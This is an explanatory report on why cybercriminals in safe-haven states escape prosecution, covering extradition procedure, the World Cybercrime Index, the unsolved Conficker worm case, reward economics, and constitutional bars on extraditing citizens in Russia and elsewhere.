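# Safe havens and non-extradition in cross-border cybercrime enforcement

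## How a cybercrime case crosses a border, and what a safe haven is

Cross-border cybercrime enforcement means finding, arresting and trying people who attack computers in one country while living in another. It depends heavily on the state where the offender lives. The usual route is extradition, in which one state formally surrenders a person to another for trial or punishment, but many states refuse it in some or all cases. A safe haven is a state that in practice neither surrenders nor punishes an offender whom another state wants. Russia is the best-documented example. A ban on self-replicating AI (systems that can set up working copies of themselves on other machines without human help) would face the same difficulty if the people running the systems lived in a state that declined to act.

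### Laws reach further than police

International law gives states wide freedom to make criminal laws about conduct abroad but almost none to enforce those laws there. The Permanent Court of International Justice drew this distinction in 1927, in a case about a collision between a French steamer and a Turkish one on the high seas that killed eight Turks. Turkey arrested a French officer once he was on Turkish soil and tried him, and France objected. The court ruled for Turkey because it found no rule against a state trying someone in its own courts for something that happened elsewhere. But it also held that no state may use its power on another's territory unless a treaty or custom allows it.

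When a man in one country locks a hospital's files in another, the hospital's country can normally treat the crime as its own, because the damage happened there. Its prosecutors can charge him and its judges can issue a warrant, but its police cannot cross the border to arrest him. That would violate the other state's sovereignty, however good the evidence, so everything after the charge needs that state's consent.

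### Handing over a person

Extradition starts with a charge, because suspicion is not enough. *The Consular Role in International Extradition* (US State Department, 2025) sets out the American procedure, which is fairly typical. The prosecutor sends the papers to the Justice Department, which checks them against the treaty. State Department lawyers check them again, and an embassy delivers the request with a translation. If the suspect looks likely to flee before then, the United States can ask for a provisional arrest. The full request must then usually arrive within 40 to 60 days, or the suspect may go free. Interpol, the international police organisation, also circulates "red notices" about fugitives. Some countries treat these as arrest warrants, but the United States does not arrest anyone on a red notice alone.

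The requested state then checks for dual criminality, meaning that the conduct is a crime in both countries, generally one that carries at least a year in prison. Older treaties instead list the crimes they cover, and these lists tend to omit conduct that became a crime after the treaty was signed. The State Department gives examples such as hijacking and money laundering, and computer intrusion raises the same problem. Even when both states punish hacking, differences in the details of their laws can obstruct extradition. The Congressional Research Service, in *An Abridged Sketch of Extradition To and From the United States* (2016), noted that some US treaty partners had found no equivalent in their own law for attempt or conspiracy. It added that many treaties permit or require refusal where the two countries disagree about jurisdiction over acts committed abroad. This is a problem for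 hacking cases because the accused may never have been in the country requesting extradition.

A court hearing follows, which is much more limited than a trial. An American judge decides whether a valid treaty exists, whether the prisoner is the person sought, whether the treaty covers the offence, and whether there is probable cause to believe he committed it. Hearsay can be enough evidence. If the judge rules against him, the prisoner cannot appeal and can only petition for habeas corpus, which allows a narrower review. A government that loses can file a new complaint with another judge.

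After a judge certifies someone for extradition, the Secretary of State makes a political decision about whether to surrender them. If the Secretary or a delegate signs a surrender warrant, escort officers collect the prisoner. The receiving state may generally try him only for the crimes for which he was extradited.

The case can fail at any of these points, and treaties supply further grounds for refusal, such as a political offence or a possible death sentence. The Congressional Research Service described a state's right to refuse to extradite its own nationals as "probably the greatest single obstacle to extradition". This kind of rule is called a nationality bar, and Russia's is in its constitution. The process also presupposes a treaty. The United States has extradition treaties with over a hundred countries and, with narrow exceptions, extradites nobody without one. The State Department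 acknowledges that some treaties nominally in force cannot be used for reasons of policy or practicality. States sometimes use deportation instead, when the wanted person is a foreigner they are willing to remove.

### Fetching the evidence

Prosecutors also need evidence, and in a computer crime much of it is stored on machines abroad. Mutual legal assistance is the formal process by which one state gathers evidence for another's criminal case. One government sends a request to the other, and officials in the receiving state check it against their own law before anyone there orders a company to produce its records.

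The Council of Europe, which drew up the 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime, counts speed among the most important conditions for this to work, because electronic evidence is so easily lost. Its committee on the convention assessed the process in 2013 and 2014 and found that replies took between six and 24 months, according to *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*, a summary by the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis. Server logs are often gone by then, because providers delete them on a schedule and a customer can move or wipe data in seconds. If an attacker relays traffic through four countries, investigators may have to make four requests in turn, because each answer reveals where to send the next one. At six months each, those requests would take two years.

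Some governments can obtain data held abroad without waiting for another country to process a request. Under the US CLOUD Act, American agencies can order a US-based company to disclose data it controls, even if the data is stored in another country. This works well when a suspect keeps his email with a large American provider, but hardly at all when he rents servers from a firm that ignores the police.

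Treaty coverage is patchy too. Eighty-two countries have joined the Budapest Convention. Russia helped prepare it but never signed, according to *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza. Russia instead proposed a treaty that became the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the UN adopted in December 2024. It provides for sharing electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, but a state may refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to think the request is a cover for persecution. The United States has not signed the convention. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories in early December 2026. Only three had ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

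### Three ways to become a haven

Governments were using the term "safe haven" by December 1997, when the G8's justice and interior ministers adopted ten principles on high-tech crime in *Meeting of Justice and Interior Ministers of The Eight* (1997). The first was that "There must be no safe havens for those who abuse information technologies." The ministers also agreed to either surrender their nationals or prosecute them at home with the same resources they would give to a serious domestic crime, to be flexible about dual criminality, and to name a contact whom foreign police could reach at any hour. Russia was one of the eight countries, according to *Statement by Attorney General Janet Reno* (Reno, 1997).

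Three years later, the UN General Assembly took up the phrase in resolution 55/63, *Combating the criminal misuse of information technologies* (2000), which it adopted without a vote. One measure in the resolution is that states should ensure that "their laws and practice eliminate safe havens", but the Assembly only "notes the value" of the measure and "invites" states to take it into account. Neither text defines a safe haven or attaches any consequence to being one.

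Still, the phrase "laws and practice" is useful because states become havens for different reasons. In some, the law forbids extradition. Several democracies, for example, bar the extradition of their own citizens, even when local police want to cooperate. That bar alone does not make a state a haven, since it can try its citizens at home for foreign crimes, but a state that neither extradites nor prosecutes them does become one.

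In other safe havens, the state is unable to act against cybercriminals. *Lawless Cyberspace* (Rodeheffer, 2025) describes the newly independent countries of the former Soviet Union as often too poor to police computer crime in the 1990s, and in some cases without the necessary laws until the 2000s. A country with no law against hacking cannot try a hacker, and it cannot extradite him because the case fails the dual criminality test. Transnistria, a strip of eastern Moldova where Russian troops have been stationed since 1992, is a more unusual case. No country recognises it as a state, so foreign police have no recognised authority there to ask for help.

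And some states could act but choose not to, typically for as long as the criminals leave domestic victims alone.

The right response to a haven depends on why it fails to act. Training and a new criminal code may turn an incapable state into a partner, but would be wasted on an unwilling one. It can be hard to tell which kind a state is, because a government that doesn't want to act can blame its constitution or its overworked detectives. A reasonable test is whether the same police make arrests for the same conduct when the victims are local.

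### Persons and machines

A safe haven can shelter an offender or the machines used in the crime, and the two may be in different countries. *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index* (Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2024) quotes the researcher Kigerl's hypothetical example of an offender in Romania who controls hijacked computers in the United States, which send spam worldwide with links to fraudulent sites in China. If the state hosting the machines cooperates but the offender's own state does not, police can seize the servers, but the offender can rent new ones.

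Authorities can also reach a suspect while infrastructure linked to him stays beyond their reach. In 2019 Ukraine's security services arrested Mikhail Rytikov in Odesa and accused him of, among other things, running a major hosting provider for the criminal underground. Such firms rent out servers and ignore abuse complaints and police requests, a trade known as bulletproof hosting. Rodeheffer reports that Rytikov kept nearly 150 servers in a basement with its own generator, and that he denies wrongdoing and says he merely resold hosting. A Seychelles shell company that security researchers connect with his service is running again, and one of the main data centres it shares traffic with is in Luhansk, in Russian-occupied Ukraine.

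Most of the machines used in cybercrime are in places where enforcement is easier. *Exploring the global geography of cybercrime and its driving forces* (2023) maps the internet addresses involved in cybercrime. Most are in high-income regions, led by North America and Europe, presumably because rich countries have more computers to rent or hijack. The location of these addresses is weak evidence of where the offenders live.

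To find out where cybercriminals are based, Bruce and colleagues surveyed 92 cybercrime investigators and intelligence professionals between March and October 2021, each with at least five years in the field. The survey covered five types of profit-driven cybercrime. For each type, the experts could name up to five countries as the most significant bases of offenders, and they rated each country from 1 to 10 for the impact of its crimes and for its offenders' professionalism and technical skill. A country's score for a type is its average rating, times the share of the 92 experts who named it, times ten. For example, a country that half the experts name, with an average rating of 9, scores 45. A similar calculation across all five types gives the overall World Cybercrime Index.

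| Rank | Country | Overall | Attacks and extortion | Scams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Russia | 58.39 | 81.34 | 21.70 |
| 2 | Ukraine | 36.44 | 50.76 | 11.20 |
| 3 | China | 27.86 | 24.24 | 15.83 |
| 4 | United States | 25.01 | 17.68 | 22.72 |
| 5 | Nigeria | 21.28 | 8.41 | 52.17 |
| 6 | Romania | 14.83 | 9.17 | 13.15 |
| 7 | North Korea | 10.61 | 25.33 | 2.17 |
| 8 | United Kingdom | 9.01 | 4.75 | 7.86 |
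| 9 | Brazil | 8.93 | 8.77 | 7.28 |
| 10 | India | 6.13 | 3.62 | 12.75 |

The "attacks and extortion" column includes ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data so that its operators can demand payment. Since no rating can exceed 10, Russia's score of 81.34 in this column means that at least 75 of the 92 experts named it, and so many experts are unlikely to have made the same mistake.

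The lower ranks are less reliable. The survey was in English, and only eight of its experts came from Africa and three from South America. A country that few of the experts work on will get few nominations, and so a low score, regardless of what its offenders do. Bruce and colleagues checked for bias towards or against the experts' own countries and found a slight tendency to rate them higher. They cite the match between their top ranks and earlier case studies as support, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experts and the case studies may draw on the same famous prosecutions.

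The data are also old. The survey closed four months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Rodeheffer finds that the war has since markedly reduced cooperation between Russian and Ukrainian cybercriminals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russia and Ukraine Top Inaugural World Cybercrime Index* described updates as "likely", but no later edition appears to have come out.

A high score on the index is evidence that capable offenders live in a country, but it does not show whether anyone there will arrest them. The index is therefore not a ranking of havens. The United States comes fourth and Britain eighth, though both prosecute hackers at home. Bruce and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may include criminals whom officials protect, but cannot say how many.

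### The chance of punishment

One can write an offender's chance of punishment as a product:

chance of punishment = identified × within reach × surrendered or tried × convicted

Each term is a probability that assumes the earlier steps succeeded. "Within reach" means the suspect is in, or travels to, a state whose police are able and willing to arrest him.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that investigators identify 50% of the offenders who live in a haven, 2% of those identified come within reach, courts surrender or try 80% of those arrested, and 90% of the trials end in conviction. About seven offenders in a thousand would then be convicted (0.5 × 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.0072). If investigators identified every offender, the figure would double to about 14 in a thousand. If the courts also surrendered or tried everyone arrested, and every trial ended in conviction, it would reach 20, the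 maximum possible while only 2% come within reach. Raising that share to 30%, with investigators and courts performing as they did at first, would bring the figure to 108 in a thousand.

Doubling a tiny number is still a gain, and identification has uses that the formula omits, such as finding servers to seize or money to freeze. The terms also affect one another. A suspect who reads his name in an indictment has good reason to stop travelling, so identifying him can make him harder to reach.

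## Finding out who did it: Conficker and the unclaimed reward

A state cannot request the extradition of someone it has not identified. No government has publicly named the people who created Conficker, one of the largest computer infections on record, so the question of extraditing them has never come up. Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It appeared in November 2008 and spread to millions of Windows machines, including some in the British, French and German armed forces. The infected machines formed a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that its creators could send instructions to. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information about who was responsible, and there is no sign that anyone collected the reward.

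### Five months of activity

The fullest history of the Conficker worm is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a "lessons learned" study that the US Department of Homeland Security paid for. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited on 23 October 2008. The first version, Conficker A, appeared on 21 November, and Conficker B followed on 29 December. Hospitals in Sheffield, England, found the worm on 800 of their computers, according to *What we’ve learned from 10 years of the Conficker mystery*, a retrospective by the Finnish security company F-Secure.

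On 12 February 2009 Microsoft announced the reward and the Conficker Working Group, a coalition of security firms, researchers and internet registries that was already blocking the web domains from which the worm could receive instructions. A modified version of the worm came out four days later, and a major rewrite followed within weeks. The Rendon Group concluded that the worm's author was watching the defenders and adapting to them. Some members of the coalition worried that he was reading their main mailing list, which had at least 300 people on it by late March.

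The press expected something terrible on 1 April, when the rewritten version was due to start looking for instructions, but nothing happened. About a week later, a final version installed two other programs on some of the machines. One was Waledac, which sent spam. The other was scareware, fake antivirus software that uses false warnings to frighten people into paying for it. The malware's authors had programmed this version to remove itself on 3 May. When the Rendon Group finished its study in mid-2010, it knew of no later version and no further attempt to send instructions.

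A decade after its release, Conficker may still have controlled as many as 500,000 unpatched machines, according to *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019). Arresting its creators could have prevented new versions, but it would not have cleaned computers that were already infected.

### Why the infection counts differ

Estimates of how many machines Conficker had infected in early 2009 range from under four million to 15 million. Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, a chronology for the body that coordinates internet domain names, noted only that the estimates "varied widely" and all ran into the millions. Much of the difference arises because people counted different things.

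Researchers could not inspect the infected computers, so they counted the internet addresses from which the worm tried to contact its creators. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, recorded about 10.5 million such addresses at SRI International, an American research institute. But internet providers often give a customer a new address, so one computer can appear in the total several times. From counts over shorter periods of a few days, the SRI researchers estimated that version A was active on fewer than a million machines and version B on fewer than three million. They thought press figures were probably too high.

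Counting addresses can also give too low a figure, because all the computers in an office may share one address. This may be why the Rendon Group's estimate for late 2009 was so wide, from five million to 13 million computers behind about six million addresses.

F-Secure had instead proposed adding up the tallies that each copy of the worm kept of the machines it had infected. The SRI researchers found that this vastly inflated the total, probably because a copy raised its tally each time it reinfected the same machine. The tallies in their own census add up to about 539 million, roughly fifty times the number of addresses. An F-Secure employee put the peak at 15 million machines. Others thought that was too high, but by 2010 nearly everyone accepted a figure above five million.

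Even on the lowest estimate, Conficker had victims almost everywhere. The SRI researchers found infected addresses in 206 countries and territories, so many governments could have claimed jurisdiction if they had identified a suspect.

### Clues that led to Ukraine

Porras and colleagues found that Conficker A skipped Ukrainian internet addresses when it looked for new victims and shut itself down on any computer set to a Ukrainian keyboard layout. Criminals in the region often spare victims at home so that the local police will leave them alone. Some analysts therefore suspected that the worm's author was Ukrainian or had ties to the country.

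Version B had no keyboard check. In the SRI census, infected Ukrainian addresses numbered about 35,000 for version A and 256,000 for version B, which the researchers took as a sign that the checks had protected some computers. This is weak evidence on its own, because the number for Algeria, which version A did not exempt, rose much more steeply, from 307 to 7,332. The checks in the code are better evidence, though a careful author could have planted them to mislead investigators.

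Version A also tried to download a scareware product called Antivirus XP. The SRI researchers linked this product to Baka Software, a business registered in Kyiv, and noted that its installer had a similar keyboard check. They thought Baka might have a relationship with the worm's authors, or the authors might be trying to divert suspicion onto a well-known fraud.

Conficker was supposed to fetch the download from TrafficConverter.biz, a website that paid hackers a commission for spreading scareware. The journalist Brian Krebs reported on his site, KrebsOnSecurity, that TrafficConverter.biz was nearing the end of a sales contest with a Lexus as first prize when Conficker appeared. On 24 November 2008, the website received more than 83 million requests from at least 179,000 addresses in 12 hours. The requested page apparently did not exist, so nobody earned anything from the requests. Krebs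 thought Conficker's creators might have been helping someone win the contest, but also that a competitor might have been trying to overwhelm the website or draw police attention to it.

The most promising clue came on 27 December 2008, two days before version B came out. The SRI researchers were monitoring a domain that only version A used, and it received two requests in version B's format. Version B did not contact any domain before 1 January. The researchers inferred that someone had either typed the requests by hand or was testing a program that combined the two versions. In either case, the sender knew about version B before its release. One of the requests came from Kyiv.

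An internet address identifies a connection, though, not the person using it. To find out who made the request, investigators would have needed the Ukrainian provider's customer records, and the Ukrainian authorities' help to get them before they disappeared.

### People who used the worm

Investigators could follow the money from the scareware of April 2009, but those who profited from it may not have written Conficker. The Rendon Group thought the author had given another criminal group access to the botnet, probably for rent. Similarly, Rodney Joffe, a director of the Working Group, said in The Register's *Conficker's 6m strong botnet confounds security probes* (2010) that different gangs were behind the scareware and Waledac, and that Conficker's authors seemed to have "a trading relationship" with them.

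In June 2011, it looked as though police might have found the people who wrote Conficker. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, announced that it had seized cash and at least 74 pieces of computer equipment from a group suspected of using Conficker to spread scareware. The FBI announced a related operation that week against a fraud that had taken $72 million from about 960,000 people. American officials seized 22 computers and servers, and police in seven other countries helped take down 25 more.

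The FBI's press materials did not mention Conficker. When KrebsOnSecurity asked about it, a spokeswoman said only that there were "indications" that a variant of the worm was one way the scareware had reached victims. The SBU had quoted an FBI agent known in the security industry as the bureau's lead investigator on Conficker, so the connection was probably more than Ukrainian publicity. But the SBU illustrated its announcement with a photograph it had already published the previous autumn, after raids on a different group. Ukrainian police arrested three people in connection with Conficker, and no record has surfaced that anyone prosecuted them.

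American prosecutors did convict two men over the fraud. Denmark arrested Mikael Sallnert, a Swede, in January 2012 and sent him to the United States two months later. He admitted setting up credit card processing for the scareware ring and was sentenced to four years, according to the Justice Department's *Payment Processor for Scareware Cybercrime Ring Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison*. Alexander Mihailovski, a Belarusian, had a similar role. Police arrested him in Vienna in late 2015, Austria extradited him, and he was also sentenced to four years, according to the Justice Department's *Belarus Native Involved in Credit Card Processing ‘Scareware’ Scheme Sentenced* (2017).

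Some accounts of Conficker list Sallnert among the people behind it, but neither of the Justice Department's announcements mentions the worm. Sallnert was processing payments for the ring by about August 2008, three months before Conficker appeared, so the fraud cannot have depended on it at the start. Card processing requires companies and bank accounts, which makes the people who do it easier to trace than someone who writes code under a false name.

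Investigators also had a suspect for Waledac. KrebsOnSecurity (2012) set out clues that a spammer called "Severa" ran it, and reported that the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus thought his real name might be Peter Levashov. Levashov later pleaded guilty in the United States to running a different botnet, Kelihos. A Krebs article reposted by Vulners reported that some security experts believe the Waledac download proves a link between Severa and Conficker. The download may well show a business connection, but a customer of the Conficker botnet could have arranged it without writing any of the worm.

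### What the authorities may know

The Rendon Group wrote that Conficker's author "has not been publicly identified", which leaves open what investigators knew privately. In 2009 Mikko Hypponen, a researcher at F-Secure, cut short a conference talk he had prepared about the gang and its motives because he had been asked the week before not to discuss an ongoing investigation, according to InternetNews's *Researchers: Conficker Still an Active Threat*. In PBS's *Book chronicles fight to save web from sophisticated computer worm*, the journalist Mark Bowden, who wrote a book about the worm, said he thought the FBI might know who the authors were and had been unable to catch them.

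Bowden wrote about Conficker again in the *New York Times* in 2019, in an article that Bekker summarised. He had obtained a December 2015 paper from a US government journal that circulated only among people with security clearances. He thought it made a strong case that Conficker's creators were criminals, not academics or a government building a weapon. Most experts, he wrote, now believed they were Ukrainians who had wanted a platform for theft and had succeeded far beyond their intentions, though some still disagreed. The paper came from the same SRI researchers who had found the early clues, so it does not independently confirm their work, although they had had six more years to gather evidence.

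Investigators probably traced Conficker to a group in Ukraine and may have had names, so the common statement that nobody ever identified the worm's authors is too strong. But no public record shows that anyone has been charged with writing it. American court documents in the scareware case were still sealed in June 2011, and a sealed indictment of Conficker's authors could exist too. If Bowden was right about the FBI, investigators identified the authors and the case failed at the arrest stage.

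Bowden argued that the botnet went unused because it had attracted so much attention that it became "too hot to use". Joffe had rejected that theory in 2010, when about six million machines were still infected. If Bowden is right, fear of the police restrained Conficker's creators even though nobody arrested them. Leaving the botnet unused would also have made them harder to find, because a gang that stops selling access to its botnet leaves detectives no new payments or customers to trace.

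### What Microsoft offered, and when it had paid

Microsoft (2009) offered $250,000 for information resulting in the "arrest and conviction" of whoever had launched Conficker, hoping to draw out someone who already knew the culprits. Informants could contact the police or a Microsoft hotline or mailbox. The announcement did not exclude anyone by nationality, but Microsoft promised nothing for a correct name that never led to a trial. Almost ten years later, F-Secure knew of no payment.

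Microsoft had started its reward programme in 2003, offering a total of $500,000 for information about two worms, Blaster and Sobig. It later offered a reward over a third, MyDoom. By February 2009 it had paid only once, according to The Register's *MS puts up $250K bounty for Conficker author*. Two people shared $250,000 for identifying Sven Jaschan, a German teenager who wrote the Sasser worm. The Register described them as former college friends of his.

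They were unusually well placed to claim a reward. They knew who he was, he lived in a country whose police were prepared to arrest him, and they had little reason to fear a teenager. In ITPro's *Microsoft offers $250,000 Conficker bounty*, Graham Cluley of the security firm Sophos doubted that the same sum would work on an organised gang making large profits. He thought the offer could do no harm, since Microsoft would lose nothing if nobody found the culprits.

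Nobody knows why the other offers failed. The people who wrote Blaster, Sobig and MyDoom may have told no one, in which case no reward would have produced an informant. Or others may have known and decided that talking was not worth the risk. One payment among a handful of offers is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

A case can move quickly where the police are willing to pursue it. InternetNews reported in *Authorities Nab Zotob Writers* that Morocco and Turkey each arrested a suspect over the Zotob worm in August 2005, the month the worm appeared. Zotob had hit several large media companies in the United States, where neither suspect lived.

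An unclaimed reward may also have some effect. The Register suggested that the possibility of betrayal would make Conficker's authors think twice before activating the botnet. They did little with it, which is consistent with that suggestion but also with Bowden's explanation, and the reward was only a small part of the attention they were getting.

### An informant's decision

Suppose someone knows who wrote a worm and cares only about money and safety. It makes sense to inform if

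reward × chance of conviction > chance of reprisal × cost of reprisal

The table applies this to four cases with invented numbers. In it, a reprisal does $1 million of harm, and the chance of one is 1% for an amateur and 5% for a gang. An identified suspect from a gang in a haven has a 2% chance of arrest and a 1.44% chance of conviction, based on the figures in the earlier formula for an offender's chance of punishment.

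| Offender | Reward | Paid on | Chance of payment | Expected payment | Expected cost of reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur, willing police | $250,000 | Conviction | 80% | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Gang in a haven | $250,000 | Conviction | 1.44% | $3,600 | $50,000 |
| Gang in a haven | $3 million | Conviction | 1.44% | $43,200 | $50,000 |
| Gang in a haven | $3 million | Arrest | 2% | $60,000 | $50,000 |

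The $250,000 reward has an expected value of $200,000 to the amateur's friend and $3,600 to the gang's acquaintance. Microsoft would have had to offer about $3.5 million for the acquaintance to break even. If the chance of the suspect coming within reach rose from 2% to 30%, the expected value of the original reward would rise to $54,000, just enough to make informing worthwhile. A reward for identifying someone therefore works poorly where the police usually cannot arrest him afterwards, because people who know his name have little reason to give it.

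The wait for payment makes the reward even less attractive. American prosecutors indicted Mihailovski in August 2012, and a court sentenced him in January 2017. An informant who had named him at the start would have waited more than four years for money that depended on his conviction. During that time, the gang would have had good reason to look for the source.

Paying on arrest reduces both problems, and in the table this is enough to change the decision. But it also means a sponsor could pay for an arrest that never leads to a trial, because police can release people after arresting them.

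The calculation leaves a lot out. A gang member who informs gives up his share of the gang's income and may incriminate himself. But people also inform for reasons other than money, such as a grudge or the hope of a lighter sentence. A lighter sentence may be worth more to a criminal than any reward, but prosecutors can offer it only to someone who fears prosecution, and few people in a haven do.

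### A name and three million dollars

The FBI had much more information about Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian whom it accuses of creating ZeuS, malware that thieves used to steal hundreds of millions of dollars from bank accounts. KrebsOnSecurity reported that in 2015 the FBI offered $3 million for information leading to his "arrest and/or conviction". The reward was twelve times Microsoft's, and an arrest without a conviction could be enough to earn it.

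Unlike Conficker's authors, Bogachev ran a business, and every customer was another person who knew something about him. He sold copies of ZeuS to other criminals for thousands of dollars each, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the FBI, Russia, and Ukraine’s failed cybercrime investigation* (2021). He was active on several criminal forums, and one of his nicknames, "Slavik", appeared in the web addresses of servers that controlled the malware. One group of customers discussed him in chat messages, which a source of Krebs's obtained by hacking the server they used.

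The FBI, working with Russian and Ukrainian agencies, tried and failed to catch Bogachev and two associates, a Ukrainian hacker known as "Tank" and a Russian money launderer named Maksim Yakubets. In 2010 Britain arrested 20 people connected with the customers' gang and charged 11. Two of the gang's members were later extradited to the United States. Ukraine detained five more, including Tank, but released them soon afterwards. In 2015 Krebs expected the rest to stay free as long as they remained in Ukraine or Russia.

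The FBI last placed Bogachev in Anapa, a Russian town on the Black Sea, and noted that he enjoyed boating and might travel along the coast. There is still no public record of his arrest. A neighbour who confirmed his address would tell the FBI little it didn't already know. The most useful tip would be advance notice that he was travelling to a country willing to arrest him.

A reward is more likely to work when the fugitive has left his safe haven or never had one. Tripwire's *Prison for man who assisted scareware scheme that targeted newspaper website* reports a reward of up to $50,000 for Peteris Sahurovs, a Latvian wanted in a separate scareware case. Latvia had arrested him in June 2011, but a court released him and he fled. According to the Justice Department's *Latvian National Pleads Guilty to “Scareware” Hacking Scheme*, the authorities located him in November 2016 and he later pleaded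 guilty in Minneapolis. It is unclear whether the reward helped find him. The reward for Bogachev is sixty times as large, but he is a Russian citizen living in Russia, where the nationality bar protects him from extradition.

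## Laws that forbid extraditing citizens, and the duty to prosecute them at home

Many countries besides Russia bar the extradition of their own citizens. Ukraine is one, so if Conficker's creators were Ukrainians living at home, Ukraine could not have surrendered them even if the FBI had proved who they were. Germany and Brazil also refuse to surrender most of their citizens, although both cooperate routinely with foreign police. To keep suspects from going unpunished, several treaties require a state that will not extradite a citizen to put the case before its own prosecutors if asked. Lawyers call this the duty to extradite or prosecute, though it rarely requires the state to hold a trial.

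### Five national rules

Article 61 of Russia's 1993 Constitution forbids deporting or extraditing citizens. The Criminal Code (Article 13) and the Criminal Procedure Code (Article 464) repeat the ban, as shown in *Extradition*, the University of Nottingham's collection of national laws. Article 63 of the Constitution, which mostly concerns non-citizens, forbids extraditing anyone persecuted for political beliefs or for conduct that is not a crime in Russia. It requires any other extradition to have a basis in federal law or a treaty.

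| Country | Where the bar is | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Constitution, Article 61 | None |
| Ukraine | Constitution, Article 25 | None for surrender to another state |
| Brazil | Constitution, Article 5 | Naturalised citizens, for ordinary crimes committed before naturalisation or for drug trafficking |
| Germany | Basic Law, Article 16 | EU states and international courts, if the law provides for it and the rule of law is respected |
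| China | Extradition Law of 2000, Article 8 | None |

China's ban on extraditing its citizens is in an ordinary statute, which its legislature could amend. Russia's is much harder to remove because it is in Article 61, part of a chapter of the Constitution that parliament cannot amend. Changing it would take a special assembly and in effect a new constitution. Under Article 61, Vladimir Putin's 2021 suggestion of exchanging cybercriminals with the United States could not lawfully have covered Russian citizens.

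Germany has gone furthest in relaxing its ban on extraditing citizens. It amended the Basic Law in 2000, and the EU then adopted a common arrest warrant under which member states surrender their own citizens to one another. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the first law implementing the warrant in 2005 because it did not protect German citizens enough, and parliament passed a new one the next year. Germany can now surrender a citizen accused of hacking to France but still not to the United States.

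States also differ over who counts as a citizen. Albania includes people with a second nationality, according to its declaration in the Dutch Treaty Database's *European Convention on Extradition*. Denmark's declaration extended the term to citizens of the other Nordic countries and to people domiciled in any of them.

Russian law gives foreigners less protection from extradition than citizens. Under Article 462 of the Criminal Procedure Code, Russia may extradite a foreigner for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity. Reciprocity means Russia can expect the other state to do the same in a similar case. The Prosecutor General or a deputy decides, and the suspect has ten days to appeal to a court.

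This does little to help American prosecutors. The United States has no extradition treaty with Russia and rarely surrenders anyone without one, so it can hardly promise reciprocity. Article 464 also allows Russia to refuse if the crime took place on Russian territory. A Belarusian who attacks American hospitals from a flat in St Petersburg arguably commits his crime in Russia as well as in the United States.

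### Why states protect their own citizens

Civil-law countries, such as France and Germany, have traditionally refused to extradite their own citizens, while common-law countries, such as Britain and the United States, have been willing to do so. Defenders of the refusal argued that a state owes its citizens protection and that a citizen has a right to be judged by his own country's courts. They also doubted that foreign courts would treat an outsider fairly. A defendant abroad might not understand the language of his trial, and his witnesses and family would be far away.

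Refusing to extradite citizens made sense in civil-law countries because they claimed the power to try their citizens for crimes committed anywhere. A Frenchman who killed someone in Spain and fled home could stand trial in France. English courts traditionally could not try an Englishman for a crime committed abroad, with a few exceptions such as murder, so he would have gone free if England had refused to extradite him. Common-law countries therefore tended to surrender their citizens, and they also saw practical advantages in holding the trial where the witnesses were. An American statute lets the Secretary of State surrender a citizen even when the treaty does not require it.

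Distrust of foreign courts is probably still the best argument for barring the extradition of citizens. Few people would want their government to send a dissident's relative to a country that fabricates charges. But courts can consider that risk case by case, as they already do for foreigners, without refusing every request for a citizen. According to an article published by the International Bar Association, even French law contains no absolute ban on extraditing nationals.

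The argument about witnesses is weaker in hacking cases. The suspect may never have left his home country, so his devices and acquaintances are there, while the victims and the damaged computers are abroad. Wherever the trial takes place, one side will have to bring much of its evidence from another country.

### Becoming a citizen, or a soldier

A nationality bar can also protect people who were foreigners when they committed the crime. *Non-Extradition of Naturalized Citizens versus Criminal Justice* (2004) warned that granting someone nationality could amount to giving them sanctuary if the state neither extradites nor prosecutes its citizens. Brazil's exception for crimes committed before naturalization addresses this problem, but Russia has no such exception.

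Under the main European extradition treaty, a state may refuse to extradite a suspect who became its citizen after committing the crime. The state goes by his nationality at the time it decides on extradition, but it may also refuse if he becomes a citizen between that decision and his surrender.

In March 2026 Russia extended similar protection to some non-citizens. Putin signed a law that forbids extraditing foreigners and stateless people who serve or have served under contract in the Russian army and took part in combat, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Bans Extradition of Foreign Nationals Who Fought in Its Army*. The ban covers extradition both for trial and to serve a sentence.

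The law is not specific to cybercrime. Recruits had reason to fear prosecution at home, because fighting for a foreign army is a crime in many countries, including some friendly to Russia. But the extradition ban as reported is not limited to that crime, so a foreign hacker who signed a contract and saw combat would apparently qualify, whatever he had done beforehand. He could also apply for Russian citizenship through a procedure that waives the language exam and the usual five years of residence.

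Few hackers are likely to take this route, given the casualties. The Moscow Times cites an estimate in *The Telegraph* that Russia had recruited around 18,000 people from 128 countries by the end of 2025 and that at least 3,300 of them had died. Still, Russia's government chose to protect these people, which Article 61 did not require.

### Refusals by states that usually cooperate

Britain extradites its own citizens and is a close American ally, but it has refused to send two prominent hacking suspects to the United States. American prosecutors charged Gary McKinnon in 2002 with breaking into 97 military and NASA computers from his home in London. He said he was looking for evidence of UFOs. After years of litigation, Home Secretary Theresa May blocked his extradition in October 2012. McKinnon had Asperger's syndrome and depression, and she concluded that he was so likely to kill himself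 that extraditing him would violate his human rights.

Lauri Love, also British, faced charges over intrusions in 2012 and 2013 into the computers of American agencies including the army and NASA. In February 2018 the High Court in London ruled against extraditing him, finding that extradition would be oppressive because of his physical and mental health. It also applied the "forum bar", a rule that Parliament introduced after the McKinnon case. The rule lets a court refuse extradition when much of the alleged conduct took place in Britain and a trial there would better serve justice.

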